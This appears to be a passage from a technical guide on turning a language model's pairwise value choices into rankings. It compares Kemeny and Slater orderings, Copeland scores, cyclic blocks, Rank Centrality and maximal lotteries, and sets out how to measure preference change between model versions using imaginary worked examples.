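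Random directions produce a fairly large ordering part in short lists. With every pair tested, it averages 2/n of the energy for n values, or 50% with four values and 12.5% with 16. In Version 1 the ordering part has 88.1% of the energy. Of the 64 possible combinations of directions for the six margins, 14 give an ordering part at least as large, so the p-value is about 22% and SigRank can't rule out random directions. Collecting more answers would not help if the margins stayed the same, because the test flips whole pairs and there are only six. Even the most orderly combination of directions would have a p-value of 6.25%.

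With 100 answers per pair, Singh and Davidov's test thus rejects a perfect fit for Version 1, but SigRank's test does not detect an ordering. These results are compatible because the answers clearly contain a cyclic part, and four values are too few to show that the directions of the margins follow an ordering. With a longer list of values, both tests could easily reject their null hypotheses, since choices can contain both a strong ordering and a real cyclic part. A significant SigRank result is therefore not evidence against cycles.

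SigRank's main advantage is that it still works when repeated answers depend on one another, a common problem with language models. Luo and Liu simulated 18 items with nine comparisons for each of 54 pairs and no true preferences. When answers about the same pair had a correlation of 0.10, a standard test for differences between Bradley-Terry scores wrongly reported a difference in 59% of the data sets, compared with 5% for SigRank. But SigRank is less sensitive. When answers were independent and there was a moderate true ordering, it detected the ordering 52% of the time, compared with 70% for the Bradley-Terry test.

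SigRank was also applied to Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbots' answers. Among eight models related to Meta's LLaMA, scores explained 79.8% of the energy. Random directions explained 26.4% on average, and none of 199,999 random sets of directions reached the scores' share. In another comparison, the model Pythia won 109 of 164 comparisons against the model Dolly. The Bradley-Terry test found a clear difference between the two, but SigRank did not, because the winner varied between languages.

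Two models can't form a cycle, so the unexplained energy in that comparison must come from disagreement between languages. Luo and Liu treated each language as a separate comparison of the same pair, and some of the 20.2% that scores left unexplained among the LLaMA models may have the same source. A study of values would have this problem if it kept different wordings of a question separate. It could avoid the problem by averaging the wordings into one margin per pair before splitting the margins, although the average can hide real differences between wordings.

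## Finding the ordering closest to the choices

Least-squares scores put the values of all three imaginary versions in the same order: honesty, kindness, fairness, tradition. For Version 2, that order contradicts two of the model's six majority choices, although other orderings contradict only one. Finding the ordering that agrees best with the choices requires a direct search. The standard method comes from the mathematician John Kemeny, who proposed a distance between orderings in 1959.

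### The distance between two orderings

The *Kemeny distance* compares two orderings pair by pair. A pair adds 2 if the orderings rank it in opposite ways, 1 if only one of them has a tie, and 0 if they agree. H-K-F-T and H-F-K-T are 2 apart because they disagree only about kindness and fairness. H-K-F-T and F-K-H-T are 6 apart. An ordering that ties honesty, kindness and fairness ahead of tradition is 3 away from each of those two, so it lies halfway between them.

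For orderings without ties, it is simpler to count each reversed pair once. This count, D, is half the Kemeny distance. It is also the smallest number of swaps between neighboring values that turns one ordering into the other. Kendall's tau puts the same count on a scale from −1 to 1:

tau = 1 − 4D / (n(n − 1))

With four values, each swap lowers tau by one third. In *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets*, Romano, Coraggio and colleagues (2026) use an extension of tau that also covers ties. It equals 1 − 2d / (n(n − 1)), where d is the Kemeny distance and n is the number of items ranked.

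Kemeny justified the distance with a list of conditions, and published the proof with J. Laurie Snell in 1962. Can and Storcken (2013), in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance*, state five:

- *Metric*: the distance is zero only between identical orderings, is the same in both directions, and is never longer than a detour through a third ordering.
- *Betweenness*: if one ordering lies between two others, the two shorter distances add up to the longer one. (Without ties, an ordering lies between two others if it agrees with them wherever they agree with each other.)
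- *Neutrality*: renaming the values changes nothing.
- *Normalization*: the smallest distance above zero is 1.
- *Reducibility*: values that both orderings arrange identically at the top or bottom don't affect the distance.

Only the Kemeny distance meets all five, and Can and Storcken proved that reducibility follows from the other four.

One step of their proof shows that a swap between the first and second values counts exactly as much as a swap between the 15th and 16th. To turn x-y-z into z-y-x, we can swap the upper two positions, then the lower two, then the upper two again, or we can start with the lower two. Betweenness makes both routes as long as the direct distance. If an upper swap adds a to a route's length and a lower swap adds b, then a + b + a = b + a + b, so a = b.

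That may not be what a developer wants. Honesty falling from first place to second in a new version probably matters more than two minor values trading places near the bottom. To reflect this, researchers could give double weight to every pair that includes honesty, which violates neutrality, or give more weight to swaps near the top, which violates betweenness. Either choice can be reasonable if they fix the weights before they see the results.

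### The ordering that contradicts the choices least

Kemeny had elections in mind, where each voter submits an ordering and the result is the ordering with the smallest total distance from all of them. A test of a language model produces win probabilities instead. Phung and Hamel (2026), in *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem*, define the score of an ordering directly from such numbers, by adding up the probability of a contrary choice for every pair:

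score = Σ P(j beats i), over all pairs in which i ranks above j

The *Kemeny ordering* is the ordering with the lowest score. If the win probabilities fit a mixture of orderings, the score is also the average number of swaps needed to get from the chosen ordering to the ones the model uses. If no mixture fits, the score can still be computed, but it doesn't have this meaning.

An ordering that follows a majority with margin m adds (1 − m)/2 to the score, and one that contradicts it adds (1 + m)/2, which is m more. Every ordering adds at least (1 − m)/2 for each majority, so we can leave that part out and define the *penalty* of an ordering as the sum of the margins of the majorities it contradicts.

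If every majority counts as 1 regardless of its size, the cost is simply the number of contradicted majorities. This unweighted form is Slater's method, which *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* (2021) describes as a special case of Kemeny's. Tradition comes last in every closest ordering of the imaginary versions, which leaves six candidates:

| Ordering | Version 1: majorities contradicted | Version 1: cost | Version 2: majorities contradicted | Version 2: cost |
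|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-K-F-T | 1 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.40 |
| K-F-H-T | 1 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.70 |
| F-H-K-T | 1 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.70 |
| H-F-K-T | 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 |
| K-H-F-T | 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 |
| F-K-H-T | 2 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.50 |

Slater's method leaves three equally good orderings for each version. Taking margins into account makes H-K-F-T the best ordering for Version 1, because it contradicts only the majority for fairness over honesty, which has a margin of 0.10. In Version 2, the two narrowest majorities in the cycle are equal, so H-F-K-T and K-H-F-T tie, each contradicting a total margin of 0.20. H-K-F-T is also the best ordering for Version 3, where it contradicts a total margin of 0.20.

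The method turns a three-way cycle into a strict order rather than a tie. If every majority counts equally, the tie is at a Kemeny distance of 3 from Version 1's choices, 1 for each pair in the cycle. H-K-F-T is at a distance of 2 because it reverses one pair. Romano and colleagues show that when the original choices contain no ties, a tie is never closer to them than the best strict order. The method ranks a ahead of b even if only 51 of 100 judges prefer a, so a Kemeny ordering doesn't show how close any of the contests were.

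The weighted form is usually better for a model's answers. When a split is nearly even, a few answers can give the wrong value the majority, but the margin is small, so the mistake has little effect on the ordering. An exact tie has a margin of zero and therefore no effect. Slater's method needs an additional rule for ties, and *The Bidirectionality-Preserving Feedback Arc Set Problem* (2026) proposes one, apparently the first designed for this purpose.

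### Why the search is hard

Finding a Kemeny ordering is equivalent to finding the lowest-weight set of majority choices whose removal breaks every cycle. Computer scientists call this a minimum feedback arc set. If we remove every choice that an ordering contradicts, the remaining choices all follow the ordering and can't form a cycle. Conversely, if removing a set of choices leaves no cycle, we can order the values so that the order contradicts none of the remaining choices. The lowest total weight is therefore the same for both problems.

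For a single circular triad, removing the narrowest majority gives the closest ordering. This can fail with more values because triads overlap. For the dog that chose among six foods, the closest orderings break all five circular triads by contradicting only two of its 15 choices: apple over meat, and one of the three choices among biscuit, pear and cheese.

One removal can affect many cycles, so the best way to break one cycle depends on how we break the others. The problem is NP-hard, which means that a method that always solved it quickly could be used to quickly solve many other problems that have no known fast method. According to *Condorcet-type properties of the linear ordering problem with ties* (2026), it is NP-hard even for an election with only four voters. Checking every ordering is feasible for 10 values, which have about 3.6 million orderings, but 16 values have about 21 trillion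 and 50 have about 3 × 10⁶⁴.

These are worst cases, and real lists are often much easier to order. If every value in one group beats every value outside it, the whole group comes first in every Kemeny ordering. Phung and Hamel describe a fast way to split a list into such groups, which one can then order separately.

### Algorithms for 10, 50 and 500 values

For lists of up to about 20 values, one can build the best ordering from the best orderings of smaller sets. Let C(R) be the lowest cost of ordering the values in a set R. Some value a must come last, which contradicts every majority that a wins against the others in R:

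C(R) = lowest over a of [C(R without a) + the sum of a's winning margins over the rest of R]

Sixteen values have only 65,536 subsets, so a computer can do this calculation in a moment. It can also count how many orderings are tied for closest to the choices. Romano and colleagues use a similar calculation for lists of top items, with at most 22 candidates.

For 50 values, the usual tool is integer programming. It uses a variable xᵢⱼ for each pair, equal to 1 if i ranks above j and 0 otherwise, and requires 1 ≤ xᵢⱼ + xⱼₖ + xₖᵢ ≤ 2 for every triad. This is the triangle inequality again, with whole numbers in place of win probabilities. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules* (2025) speeds up the search by first fixing pairs whose order is certain to hold in at least one optimal ordering. Romano and colleagues added a triad's constraint only when a provisional answer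 violated it. On a desktop computer, they solved 3,600 simulated problems with 10 to 50 items in at most 26 seconds each.

Lists of 500 items, the number of outcomes Mazeika and colleagues used, are near the limit of exact methods. Romano and colleagues needed 71 seconds to solve one list of 170 items exactly and 37 minutes for another of 351. Their approximate method, BOLT, took less than a second on each. It starts from several orderings and moves one item at a time as long as this improves the result. It found the optimum for the shorter list and came close for the longer one.

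BOLT is less reliable when the judges disagree strongly. In the simulations with the most disagreement, it found the optimum for only 7% of the solved problems with 100 items, although its scores were still very close to the best possible. When Romano and colleagues gave BOLT fewer starting points and it missed the optimum, its ordering typically differed from the optimal one on about 2% of pairs, which would be roughly 2,500 pairs among 500 values. Two versions with nearly identical preferences could therefore get noticeably different orderings just because the search stopped in different places.

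Phung and Hamel report that sorting values by their total win probability gives an ordering whose score is at most five times the lowest possible. When every pair has the same number of answers, sorting by the least-squares scores gives the same ordering. The guarantee is for the worst case, so it is a poor guide to how good a particular ordering is. For Version 2, sorting by total win probability gives a score of 1.75, only 13% above the lowest possible score of 1.55.

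### Several equally good orderings

Most software returns one optimal ordering even when there are others. Cameron, Charmot and Pulaj (2021), in *On the Linear Ordering Problem and the Rankability of Data*, point out that a simple cycle of three has three optimal orderings, any two of which are two swaps apart. If 16 values contain five such cycles stacked one above another, there are 243 optimal orderings, and some of them are ten swaps apart. De, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Parameterized Aspects of Distinct Kemeny Rank Aggregation*, give the extreme case of two voters who submit opposite orderings, which makes every possible ordering optimal.

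Slater's method often produces ties for the best ordering. In *Maps of Tournaments* (2026), only 236 of 368 tournaments had a unique Slater winner. In the other 36%, even first place depended on which of the tied orderings one picked.

Ties between optimal orderings can distort a comparison between versions. Under Slater's method, the closest optimal orderings of Versions 1 and 2 are one swap apart, while any two optimal orderings of Version 1 are two swaps apart. A program that breaks ties at random could therefore report a larger change between two runs on Version 1 than between Version 1 and Version 2.

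The best remedy is to report all the optimal orderings for each version, together with the smallest and largest number of swaps between the two sets. Comparing a version with itself shows how much of the range comes from tie-breaking alone:

| Comparison | Slater: smallest | Slater: largest | Weighted: smallest | Weighted: largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 with itself | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Version 2 with itself | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
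| Version 1 with Version 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Version 1 with Version 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If the smallest distance is zero, the two versions share at least one optimal ordering, so the orderings are no evidence of change. If it is above zero, no way of breaking ties can make the versions' orderings match, although sampling noise could still explain the difference. The largest distance is hard to interpret alone because it can be 2 even when a version is compared with itself.

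When there are too many optimal orderings to list, an integer program can directly find the smallest and largest distances between one version's optimal orderings and the other's. Cameron and colleagues search for two optimal orderings of the same data that agree on as few pairs as possible. To compare versions, one would instead require each ordering to be optimal for its own version. Minimizing the number of pairs they agree on would then give the largest distance, and maximizing it would give the smallest.

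With real answers, near-ties matter as much as exact ones. If each pair gets 20 answers, changing one answer moves a margin by 0.10, enough to leave Version 2 with a single best ordering. De and colleagues therefore also list orderings whose score is within a chosen factor of the best, and *Diversity in Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (2021) looks for near-optimal orderings that are as far apart as possible. Including these orderings in the comparison makes the result less likely to depend on one or two answers.

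Even the full set of optimal orderings can understate a change. All three majorities in the cycle reverse between Versions 1 and 2, but the weighted orderings are only one swap apart. Each ordering must contradict one of its own version's majorities, so comparing the orderings misses part of the reversal.

### Why scores can give a different order

No ordering predicts more of the model's answers than a Kemeny ordering. Cameron and colleagues call the share it predicts *hindsight accuracy*. For Version 1, H-K-F-T predicts 75.8% of answers if every pair is equally common. Predicting the majority winner of each pair, without an ordering, would raise this only to 77.5%. Most of the errors therefore occur because the model doesn't always choose the same option from a pair, and the cycle adds less than two percentage points.

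Least-squares scores instead fit the sizes of the margins, so they can rank a value above one that beats it. In Version 2, kindness beats honesty by 0.20, but honesty has the higher score because it beats fairness by 0.50. In the earlier A, B, C example, the scores put B first, although A beats both B and C. The Kemeny ordering is A-B-C, which agrees with all three pairwise preferences.

Adding C to the list moves B ahead of A in the scores. A Kemeny ordering avoids this effect, since a value that loses to all the others can't change their order. But it can change abruptly when a narrow majority reverses, whereas scores change gradually. When comparing versions, scores are better for measuring how much preferences shifted, and Kemeny orderings are better for checking whether the best overall order is still the same.

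### Proposals to repair inconsistent preferences

Some writers want to use these methods to change preferences as well as describe them. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, a forum post, considers an AI assistant serving a gambler whose circular preferences lead to predictable losses. The post compares two ways to produce a consistent version of those preferences, which the assistant might then act on.

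One method is to find the orderings that require the fewest added or removed preferences. The post proves that this is equivalent to removing a smallest set of preferences whose removal breaks every cycle, then listing all the orderings that fit the rest. If every pair has a winner, the result is the same as Slater's. The other method is to rank the options by least-squares scores, which is fast and gives a single result if ties are acceptable.

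According to the post, the fewest-edits method returns an average of 4.9 orderings for four options and 9.4 for five. These averages cover all possible sets of preferences, including those with missing or two-way preferences, so they are too high for a test in which every pair has a winner. In such a test with four values, 48 of the 64 possible sets of preferences have one optimal ordering and the other 16 have three, for an average of 1.5.

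The post also measures how often each method preserves the consistent parts of the preferences. With five options, the average was 96.9% for fewest edits and 93.2% for least squares. The true gap may be larger, because the post seems to count a tie in the least-squares result as preserving a preference in either direction.

Least squares leaves consistent preferences unchanged if they are all equally strong and cover every pair. In other cases, it can overrule more preferences than necessary, as in the A, B, C example and Version 2. The weighted Kemeny method is therefore better for keeping as much of the original preferences as possible. In a perfectly balanced cycle, however, it has to overrule one of three equally strong preferences arbitrarily, while least squares leaves the options tied.

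Both methods assume that a cycle is a mistake. If the cycle comes from a mixture of orderings, each answer is already consistent with one of them, and repairing the cycle would impose a single ordering on answers that followed different ones.

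## Ranking values without breaking the cycles

A Kemeny ordering must overrule at least one majority in every cycle. Other tournament methods leave the cycles alone and produce ties, groups or weights instead of a strict order. For the imaginary model, they give these results, with the values in the order honesty, kindness, fairness, tradition:

| Method | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
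| Copeland scores | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 0 |
| Cyclic blocks | {H, K, F} above {T} | {H, K, F} above {T} | {H, K, F} above {T} |
| Rank Centrality | 0.40, 0.30, 0.26, 0.03 | 0.39, 0.33, 0.25, 0.03 | 0.32, 0.29, 0.27, 0.12 |
| Maximal lottery | 0.44, 0.11, 0.44, 0 | 0.22, 0.56, 0.22, 0 | 0.39, 0.22, 0.39, 0 |

### Copeland scores

A value's *Copeland score* is the number of other values it beats by majority. The number of circular triads is calculated from these same counts. The score is easy to explain, and it gives the three values in each version's cycle the same score.

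If every pair of values has a winner, any cycle forces at least two values to have the same score. Collecting more answers won't remove the tie if the cycle is real.

The score also doesn't depend on which values a value beats. *Tournament Solutions*, by Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, gives an example with four options, in which *a* beats *b* and *c*, *b* beats *c* and *d*, *c* beats *d*, and *d* beats *a*. Options *c* and *d* both score 1, although *c*'s only win is over *d* and *d*'s only win is over *a*, one of the two top scorers.

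### The top cycle and cyclic blocks

The *top cycle*, or Smith set, is the smallest group whose members all beat every value outside it. Removing it and repeating this with the remaining values divides the list into *cyclic blocks*. Within a block, a chain of majorities leads from each value to every other. Every value in a higher block beats every value in a lower one, so the order of the blocks contradicts no majority.

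We can find the blocks from the Copeland scores. When the n values are sorted by score, the top k beat everything below them exactly when their scores add up to k(k − 1)/2 + k(n − k). In Version 1, the top three scores add up to 6, which equals 3 + 3, so there is a boundary above tradition. A higher boundary would require the top score to be 3 or the top two to add up to 5, but the top score is 2 and the top two add up to 4. Since the scores determine the blocks, any change in the blocks also changes the scores.

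A value belongs to the top cycle if a chain of majorities leads from it to every other value. Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2025) show in *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* that proving this for one value among n takes only n − 1 well-chosen majorities. With 16 values, that is 15 of the 120 pairs, so researchers could ask extra questions to confirm those 15. In Version 1, honesty is in the top cycle because it has majorities over kindness and tradition, and kindness has a majority over fairness. All three majorities are at least 0.70. Fairness's place depends on its majority of 0.55 over honesty. If that majority were a sampling error, honesty would be alone at the top and every value would have its own block.

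The opposite error, merging values that should be ranked separately, is just as easy to make. If 16 values are in perfect order except that the last one beats the first, they all form a single block. *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* (2018) cites a 1962 result that in a large tournament where coin flips decide every match, the top cycle almost always includes every option. A large block may therefore result from only one or two narrow majorities going the wrong way.

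### Random walks and Rank Centrality

Random-walk methods give more credit for beating a strong value. They work like a table tennis club where the winner stays at the table and faces a random challenger. A player's score is the long-run share of time they hold the table. If the option preferred by the majority always wins its match, options a, b, c and d in Brandt and colleagues' example score 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. Option d now ranks above c because its one win is over a.

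*Rank Centrality*, which Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012), in *Rank Centrality*, introduced, uses win probabilities instead of majorities. When a test covers every pair, the walk moves from value i to value j with probability P(j beats i)/(n − 1) and otherwise stays at i. The scores are the walk's *stationary distribution*, the shares at which as much probability enters each value as leaves it. In Version 1, honesty's share is 0.402, and the probability leaving it at each step is

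0.402 × (0.30 + 0.55 + 0.05) / 3 ≈ 0.12

The same amount arrives from the other values:

(0.303 × 0.70 + 0.262 × 0.45 + 0.033 × 0.95) / 3 ≈ 0.12

If preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model exactly, the shares are proportional to exp(sᵢ), so the method recovers the model's scores. In Negahban and colleagues' simulations from that model, the method was about as accurate as the usual fit. Both results assume the model holds, so they don't justify using the method on preferences with cycles.

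We can measure how far the shares move between versions by their *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. The total variation is only 0.026 from Version 1 to Version 2, and the order stays the same, even though every majority in the cycle reverses. It is 0.095 from Version 1 to Version 3, mainly because tradition loses by less. Rank Centrality mostly reflects how often values win overall, so changes within a cycle have little effect on it.

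The walk also works poorly for very decisive models. If a model always picks honesty over every other value, the walk never leaves honesty, so honesty scores 1 and the rest score 0. Negahban and colleagues suggest adding imaginary wins to both sides of each pair, and consider one win each a reasonable default. As with the half-wins added to log-odds, the scores then depend on the number of answers.

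### Maximal lotteries

A cycle at the top means that no single value beats all the others (such a value is called a Condorcet winner). But we can still find a random choice of values that no single value beats on average. A *maximal lottery* gives each value i a probability pᵢ such that, for every value j,

Σᵢ pᵢ mᵢⱼ ≥ 0

where mᵢⱼ is the margin of i over j. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, note that such a lottery always exists, is almost always unique, and is quick to compute by linear programming. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) uses the method to rank AI agents.

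When the top cycle has three values, the lottery draws each one with probability proportional to the margin between the other two. In Version 1, the weights are 0.40 for honesty (the margin of kindness over fairness), 0.10 for kindness (fairness over honesty) and 0.40 for fairness (honesty over kindness). Dividing by their total of 0.90 gives probabilities of 4/9, 1/9 and 4/9. With these probabilities, the lottery breaks even against each of the three values and easily beats tradition. Against kindness, for example, its expected gain from drawing honesty is 4/9 × 0.40, which equals its expected loss from drawing fairness.

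The margins in Version 2's cycle are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.50, so the probabilities are 2/9, 5/9 and 2/9. The total variation between the two lotteries is 4/9, compared with 1/9 between Versions 1 and 3. Under Rank Centrality, the change between Versions 1 and 3 is the larger of the two. The lottery gives tradition no weight in any version, so it does not show tradition's improvement in Version 3.

Reversing the cycle does not by itself change the lottery's weights. If all three majorities in Version 1's cycle reversed but kept their sizes, every gain would become a loss of the same size and vice versa, so the lottery would still break even against each value in the cycle and the weights would stay at 4/9, 1/9 and 4/9. The weights differ in Version 2 because the margin between honesty and fairness grew. Some forms of the method use only the winner of each pair, not the margin, and give honesty,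 kindness and fairness one third each in all three versions.

A small change in one win probability can also make the lottery jump. If fairness beat honesty in Version 1 with probability 0.51 instead of 0.55, honesty and fairness would each have a weight of about 0.49. If that win probability were 0.49, honesty would beat every other value and have all the weight. The total variation between these two lotteries is 0.51, which is more than between Versions 1 and 2.

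Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with up to 30 options, under several assumptions about how voters' preferences arise, in which the lottery gave positive weight to fewer than four options on average. On a list of 16 values, many changes would therefore occur among values with no weight, and the lottery would not show them. Computing a separate lottery for each cyclic block would reveal some of these changes.

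### A lottery weight is not the strength of a value

Kindness has the same total wins in Versions 1 and 2. Its weight rose to 5/9 in Version 2 because the margin between honesty and fairness grew, so the increase does not show that the model cares about kindness more than before.

A value can even lose weight when it beats another value by a larger margin. If honesty's margin over kindness in Version 1 rose from 0.40 to 0.80 and nothing else changed, honesty's weight would fall from 0.44 to about 0.31. Fairness would rise to about 0.62 because it beats honesty, and kindness would have a weight of about 0.08. Brandt and colleagues warn that the probabilities need not represent strength, and that choosing the option with the highest probability can penalize an option for winning more often.

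The weights do have a direct meaning in Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to produce responses that no rival model's responses beat on average. Each weight is how often the model should give a particular response. Liu and colleagues prove that the solution mixes several responses exactly when no response beats all the others. In a test of values, the weights don't describe how often the model acts on each value or follows a particular ordering.

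### How far methods can disagree

Methods that score each item can produce different orders from the same comparisons. *Pairwise ranking* (Tran, 2011) compares three such methods: least squares, the principal eigenvector and the tropical eigenvector. The principal eigenvector method gives each item a score proportional to the sum of its win ratios against the other items, weighted by those items' scores. The tropical eigenvector method keeps only the largest term in that sum. Tran proves that for any two of the three methods and any two orders of the same four or more items, some set of pairwise comparisons makes one method return one order and the other method return the other. Two of these methods could therefore rank 16 values in exactly opposite orders from the same data.

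The methods disagree because of the cyclic part. To make least squares and the tropical eigenvector disagree, Tran starts with comparisons that have no ordering part. Least squares then leaves all the items tied, while the tropical eigenvector ranks them. Adding a faint ordering determines the least-squares order without changing the tropical one. All three methods agree when there is no cyclic part, and they always agree when there are only three items.

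Such data can look ordinary. In one of Tran's examples, the data pass a common test of consistency, and if we read the ratios as odds, all the win probabilities lie between 0.39 and 0.61. Least squares and the principal eigenvector rank the items 3, 4, 1, 2, but the tropical eigenvector ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4.

Tran's theorem shows that these conflicts can occur, but not how often. Results from Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, seem to offer some reassurance. They used 72 methods to rank 20 language models on four mathematics benchmarks, with 80 attempts at each question. Kendall's tau between a method's ranking and the ranking by accuracy averaged 0.93 to 0.95, depending on the benchmark, and between 19 and 34 methods matched the accuracy ranking exactly.

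However, their data can't contain a majority cycle. One model beats another on an attempt if it answers correctly and the other doesn't, so its wins minus its losses always equal the difference between their numbers of correct answers, which leaves no cyclic part. Even without cycles, a few voting rules had a tau as low as 0.68. The study gives no reason to expect agreement on values with a substantial cyclic part, so researchers should choose the method before they see either version's results.

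### Near-duplicate values

A list of values may include both honesty and candor. Suppose we add candor to Version 1, with the same margins as honesty against kindness, fairness and tradition, and let honesty beat candor with probability 0.51. The model's choices between kindness and fairness have not changed, but most of the methods now compare the two differently:

| Method | Kindness, without candor | Fairness, without candor | Kindness, with candor | Fairness, with candor |
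|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Least squares | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Rank Centrality | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Maximal lottery | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

Fairness beats honesty and honesty beats kindness, so each added copy of honesty helps fairness and hurts kindness. One copy is enough to reverse the order of kindness and fairness under least squares, Rank Centrality and Bradley-Terry. The weighted Kemeny ordering stays the same with one copy, but four copies would put fairness first.

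Including candor also makes the Copeland scores of Versions 1 and 2 differ. Honesty and fairness lead in Version 1 with 3 wins each, while honesty and kindness lead in Version 2 with the same number. Including a synonym can therefore determine whether Copeland scores show a change between versions.

The cyclic blocks are more stable, since candor joins the block of honesty, kindness and fairness and nothing else moves. The lottery also keeps the weights stable, because near-duplicates share the weight that one of them would have had alone and every other weight stays the same. Brandl and Brandt (2026) prove in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that, given a few basic requirements, maximal lotteries are the only method with two properties. The first is this treatment of near-duplicates, which also covers how they divide their shared weight. The second is that if two groups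 of voters produce the same lottery, pooling their votes produces it too. For a language model, the groups could be two wordings of the same questions.

A drawback of the rule for dividing the shared weight is that, between two values, the majority winner gets all of it. Honesty keeps 4/9 and candor gets 0, although the model chooses candor over honesty 49% of the time. If that figure rose to 51%, the 4/9 would pass to candor, a change as large, in total variation, as the one between Versions 1 and 2. Adding up the weights of near-synonyms before comparing lotteries is safer. Real synonyms will also have slightly different margins against other values, so the protection is only approximate.

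### Which method for which question

The weighted Kemeny method is the best choice for a published ordering because it produces the ordering that conflicts least with the model's answers. Marking the block boundaries in that ordering shows readers which positions depend on breaking a cycle.

| Question | Method | Versions 1 and 2 | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any cycle? | Copeland scores | Yes in both, because three values tie | Exact ties within pairs |
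| Which values are on top? | Top cycle | Honesty, kindness and fairness in both | Narrow majorities that hold the group together |
| Which groups are separable? | Cyclic blocks | {H, K, F} above {T} in both | Single upsets that merge blocks |
| Which values win often, especially against strong rivals? | Rank Centrality | H, K, F, T in both | Near-duplicates and values that always win |
| Which random choice of values does no rival beat on average? | Maximal lottery | 4/9, 1/9, 4/9, 0 and 2/9, 5/9, 2/9, 0 | Jumps when a narrow majority reverses |
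| Which ordering should we publish? | Weighted Kemeny, with block boundaries marked | H-K-F-T; then H-F-K-T or K-H-F-T | Other orderings that are as good or nearly as good |

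## Measuring the change between two versions

Every method of ranking values leaves out some of the model's choices, so two versions can get the same ranking after a large change. To measure the change itself, one can skip the ranking and compare the margins pair by pair:

1. Ask both versions about the same pairs of values, with the same prompts and the same number of repeats.
2. Run the whole test on each version a second time, to see how much its answers vary when the model hasn't changed.
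3. Count the pairs whose majority winner differs between the versions, and add up the squared changes in the margins.
4. Split the changes into an ordering part and a cyclic part.
5. Check whether the changes are larger than those between two runs of the same version.

### Keeping the test the same

A change of prompt can have as large an effect as a change of model. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) put 18 dilemmas to eight models in two languages and found that the choice probabilities differed between the languages by about 0.20 on average. By the same measure, the imaginary model changes by 0.15 from Version 1 to Version 2 and by 0.12 from Version 1 to Version 3. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's fitted scores correlated strongly across seven languages. Both findings can be true because a correlation between fitted scores is unaffected by any shift that affects all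 the scores alike, and it doesn't measure the cyclic part of the preferences.

Repeating the comparison with several prompts helps. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had two versions of Claude Opus review the same 24 papers. When the prompt said that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Other changes to the prompt moved either model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79 points, so the prompts affected the size of the gap but couldn't explain it.

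Margins should also be available separately for each order of the options. If a new version starts answering "A" to everything, its margins averaged over both orders all become zero, which could look like a loss of values.

A model's name doesn't always identify a single version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a name that the provider can reassign to updated versions. The balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations reversed between the two tests. Chawla and colleagues used downloadable models partly to avoid this problem.

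### Tournament distance and the energy of the difference

The *tournament distance* is the number of pairs whose majority winner differs between two versions. If neither version has cycles, it is half the Kemeny distance between their orderings, but it works equally well when there are cycles. The other basic measure is the energy of the difference, the sum of the squared changes in the margins.

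| Pair | Change from Version 1 to 2 | Change from Version 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| H over K | −0.60 | −0.05 |
| K over F | −0.60 | −0.05 |
| F over H | −0.60 | +0.10 |
| H over T | 0 | −0.45 |
| K over T | 0 | −0.40 |
| F over T | 0 | −0.35 |
| Tournament distance | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Energy of the difference | 1.08 | 0.50 |
| Energy of its ordering part | 0 | 0.50 |
| Energy of its cyclic part | 1.08 | 0 |

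The two measures are useful together because each misses something. Tournament distance is zero between Versions 1 and 3, although every margin changed. It also counts a drop in win probability from 0.51 to 0.49 as a full reversal, although that drop adds very little to the energy of the difference.

The last two rows come from applying the least-squares split to the changes in the margins instead of the margins themselves, which is valid because the split is linear. With complete data, a value's score is its average margin, so the change in its score is the average change in its margins. The ordering part of the difference therefore equals the difference between the two ordering parts, and the same is true of the cyclic parts.

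From Version 1 to Version 2, honesty loses 0.60 against kindness and gains 0.60 against fairness. No value's average changes, so the whole difference is cyclic. From Version 1 to Version 3, the scores change by −0.15 for honesty, −0.10 for kindness, −0.05 for fairness and +0.30 for tradition. These score changes reproduce all six pairwise changes exactly, so the whole difference is in the ordering part. The order of the values stays the same, but each score is half its old size, so the model follows that order less decisively.

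### The cosine between cyclic parts

To see whether two versions have the same cycles, one can compare the directions of their cyclic parts. If cᵢⱼ and dᵢⱼ are the residuals of the two versions, the cosine is

cos = Σ cᵢⱼdᵢⱼ / √(Σ cᵢⱼ² × Σ dᵢⱼ²)

The residuals in the cycle of honesty, kindness and fairness are +0.30 in Versions 1 and 3 and −0.30 in Version 2. The cycle is reversed in Version 2, so the cosine is −1 between Versions 1 and 2 and +1 between Versions 1 and 3.

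The cosine between the two versions' cyclic parts can be +1 even if the cycles are a tenth as strong in one version as in the other, so the energies of both parts should be reported with it.

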